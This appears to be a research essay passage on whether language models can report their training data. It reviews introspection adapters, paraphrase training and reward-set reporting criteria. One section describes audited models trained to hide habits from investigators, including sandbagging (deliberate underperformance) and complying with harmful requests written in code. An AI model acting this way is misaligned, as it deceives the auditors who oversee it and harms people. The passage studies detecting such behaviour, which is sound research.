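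*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's explanations of itself with another model's explanations of it. In one task, the target model, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. A trained explainer then predicted whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. On new questions, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B got this exactly right 83 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 9 percent for Qwen3-8B without training.

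But the advantage may come from similarity between the explainer and the model it explains, rather than from a model's special access to itself. In another task, explainers described what parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity represented. They trained on individual features of that activity and were tested on whole activity patterns. Predictions based on the descriptions correlated with the actual activity at 0.50 when the explainer was Llama-3.1-8B itself, 0.49 when it was the close relative Llama-3-8B, and 0.21 when it was Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues suggest that similar methods might one day summarise the training examples that influenced a model, but they didn't test this.

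In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the study design that would be easiest to adapt. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, giving each a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter to make every copy describe its own habit. In a second round, they trained the adapter further to favor accurate descriptions over invented ones.

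They tested the adapter on 56 models that had hidden habits and that other researchers had trained not to confess them. An automated investigator with access to the adapter identified the habit 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. In smaller models trained without the second round, success on new habits of familiar kinds rose with model size, from 38 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77 percent at 14 billion. A very small adapter in a single layer reached 69 percent of the full adapter's performance, which suggests that the models already had much of the information and that the adapter mainly helped them report it.

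False alarms were a serious problem. When the adapter had nothing familiar to report, it often described habits from its own training set. With the adapter, two models trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, reported some form of sandbagging in 33 percent of responses, but models with other hidden habits also did so in 16 percent. A single report of sandbagging is therefore only about twice as likely from a model trained to sandbag as from one with a different hidden habit (a likelihood ratio of about 2).

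### From habits to particular texts

These studies show that training can make a model's self-reports depend more closely on what its weights contain, sometimes even in cases outside the training examples. They also support training one adapter across many copies of a model. For familiarity reports, each copy would be trained on different passages, and the adapter would have to give the probability that the copy was trained on a given passage, instead of a description.

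A text that appeared only once or twice in training leaves much weaker evidence than a learned habit, which affects a model's behaviour across many situations. A model can judge whether it can answer a question by trying to answer it, and can judge the effect of a hint by working out its answer without the hint. The closest equivalent for exposure is trying to continue the passage, which works only if the model remembers the words. Training would therefore probably help first with heavily repeated texts, which leave the strongest traces.

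Shenoy and colleagues found that a report about a model's habits can miss the content of its training data. They fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in code. For seven of them, the adapter's reports revealed the compliance at least once in five attempts but never mentioned the code. The researchers explain that the code's name appeared only in users' messages, which were not part of the behaviour the models learned.

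Reports about pretraining may also be harder to elicit than reports about later fine-tuning. When a model acquired two hidden habits after the adapter was trained, the adapter described them in 22 and 26 percent of responses. The rates were 8 and 10 percent when the habits were already present in the model used to train the adapter. Most texts people want to ask about are pretraining texts, so success with freshly fine-tuned passages wouldn't be enough.

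### How later training changes willingness

Developers also train chatbots for goals other than accurate familiarity reports, and this training can move a model's criterion without erasing its memory. Suppose a model has a d′ of 1 and labels 69 percent of seen texts and 31 percent of unseen texts as seen. If later training raises its criterion by 1.5 standard deviations, those rates will fall to 16 percent and 2 percent. The model will appear to have forgotten most of its training data, although its d′ is still 1.

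Training to avoid reproducing protected text is one such pressure. In *ParaPO* (2025), Chen, Brahman and colleagues collected passages that a model could reproduce almost exactly, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. In one version, they added an instruction to the prompt that either allowed or forbade copying, and trained the model to prefer the original passages when copying was allowed.

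Before this version of the training, the chat model Tulu 3 could recite the openings of 28 percent of a set of well-known books and poems on request. Afterwards it could recite 27.5 percent when the prompt allowed copying and 10.5 percent when the prompt forbade it. The weights were the same in both cases, so the lower figure reflects less willingness to recite, not lost memory. A simpler version without such instructions reduced another model's score from 26.5 to 1.5 percent, but that result alone can't show whether the model had forgotten the texts or only stopped reciting them.

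Ordinary chat training can reduce copying too. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B closely reproduced the original continuations of 16 percent of a set of book excerpts. Afterwards it did so for about 2 percent, while its ability to recite well-known works on request improved slightly. Training a model not to copy a book may plausibly also make it less likely to report having seen the book, but Chen and colleagues didn't ask any of these models whether they had seen the texts, so this remains a conjecture. Training a model to prefer paraphrases could also distort tests such as DE-COP, perhaps by making the model choose the original less often than chance.

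Developers may also train models to say that they can't know what was in their training data. This disclaimer is often reasonable, and copyright claims would give a developer another reason to encourage it. But we can't tell from chat models' stock denials how they learned to give them, so this pressure is also a conjecture. Training on answers that people like could have the opposite effect, if people prefer a model that claims to know their favourite book. The nearest evidence is that Cacioli found a more liberal criterion in an instruction-trained model, but for factual answers rather than reports of exposure.

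The reward can set the model's criterion for saying "yes". In the third stage of Fu and colleagues' method, the main rewards are 2 points for saying "yes" and answering correctly, −2 for saying "yes" to an unanswerable question and getting it wrong, 0.5 for a well-explained "no", and −1 for saying "no" to an answerable question. If the model answers every answerable question correctly, "yes" has the higher expected reward once the chance that the question is answerable exceeds about 45 percent. Larger penalties for false claims would raise that cutoff. These rewards also depend only on which side of the cutoff the model chooses, and training with them pushed nearly every J close to 0 or 1 in one model. A developer who wants graded familiarity reports should therefore reward the stated probability with a proper scoring rule.

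To separate a model's willingness to say "yes" from its memory, a tester can ask about the same labelled texts before and after each stage of training and compare both the share of "yes" answers and the AUC of J. If the share changes but the AUC does not, recalibration is probably enough. If the AUC falls too, the developer can check the model's loss on those texts to see whether the trace has weakened or only the reports have become less accurate. A fixed cutoff can be misleading. After two more batches of facts, the AUC of Fu and colleagues' unchanged adapter had fallen by only 0.044, but the share of wrongly answered questions that the model claimed it could answer had risen from 46 to 75 percent.
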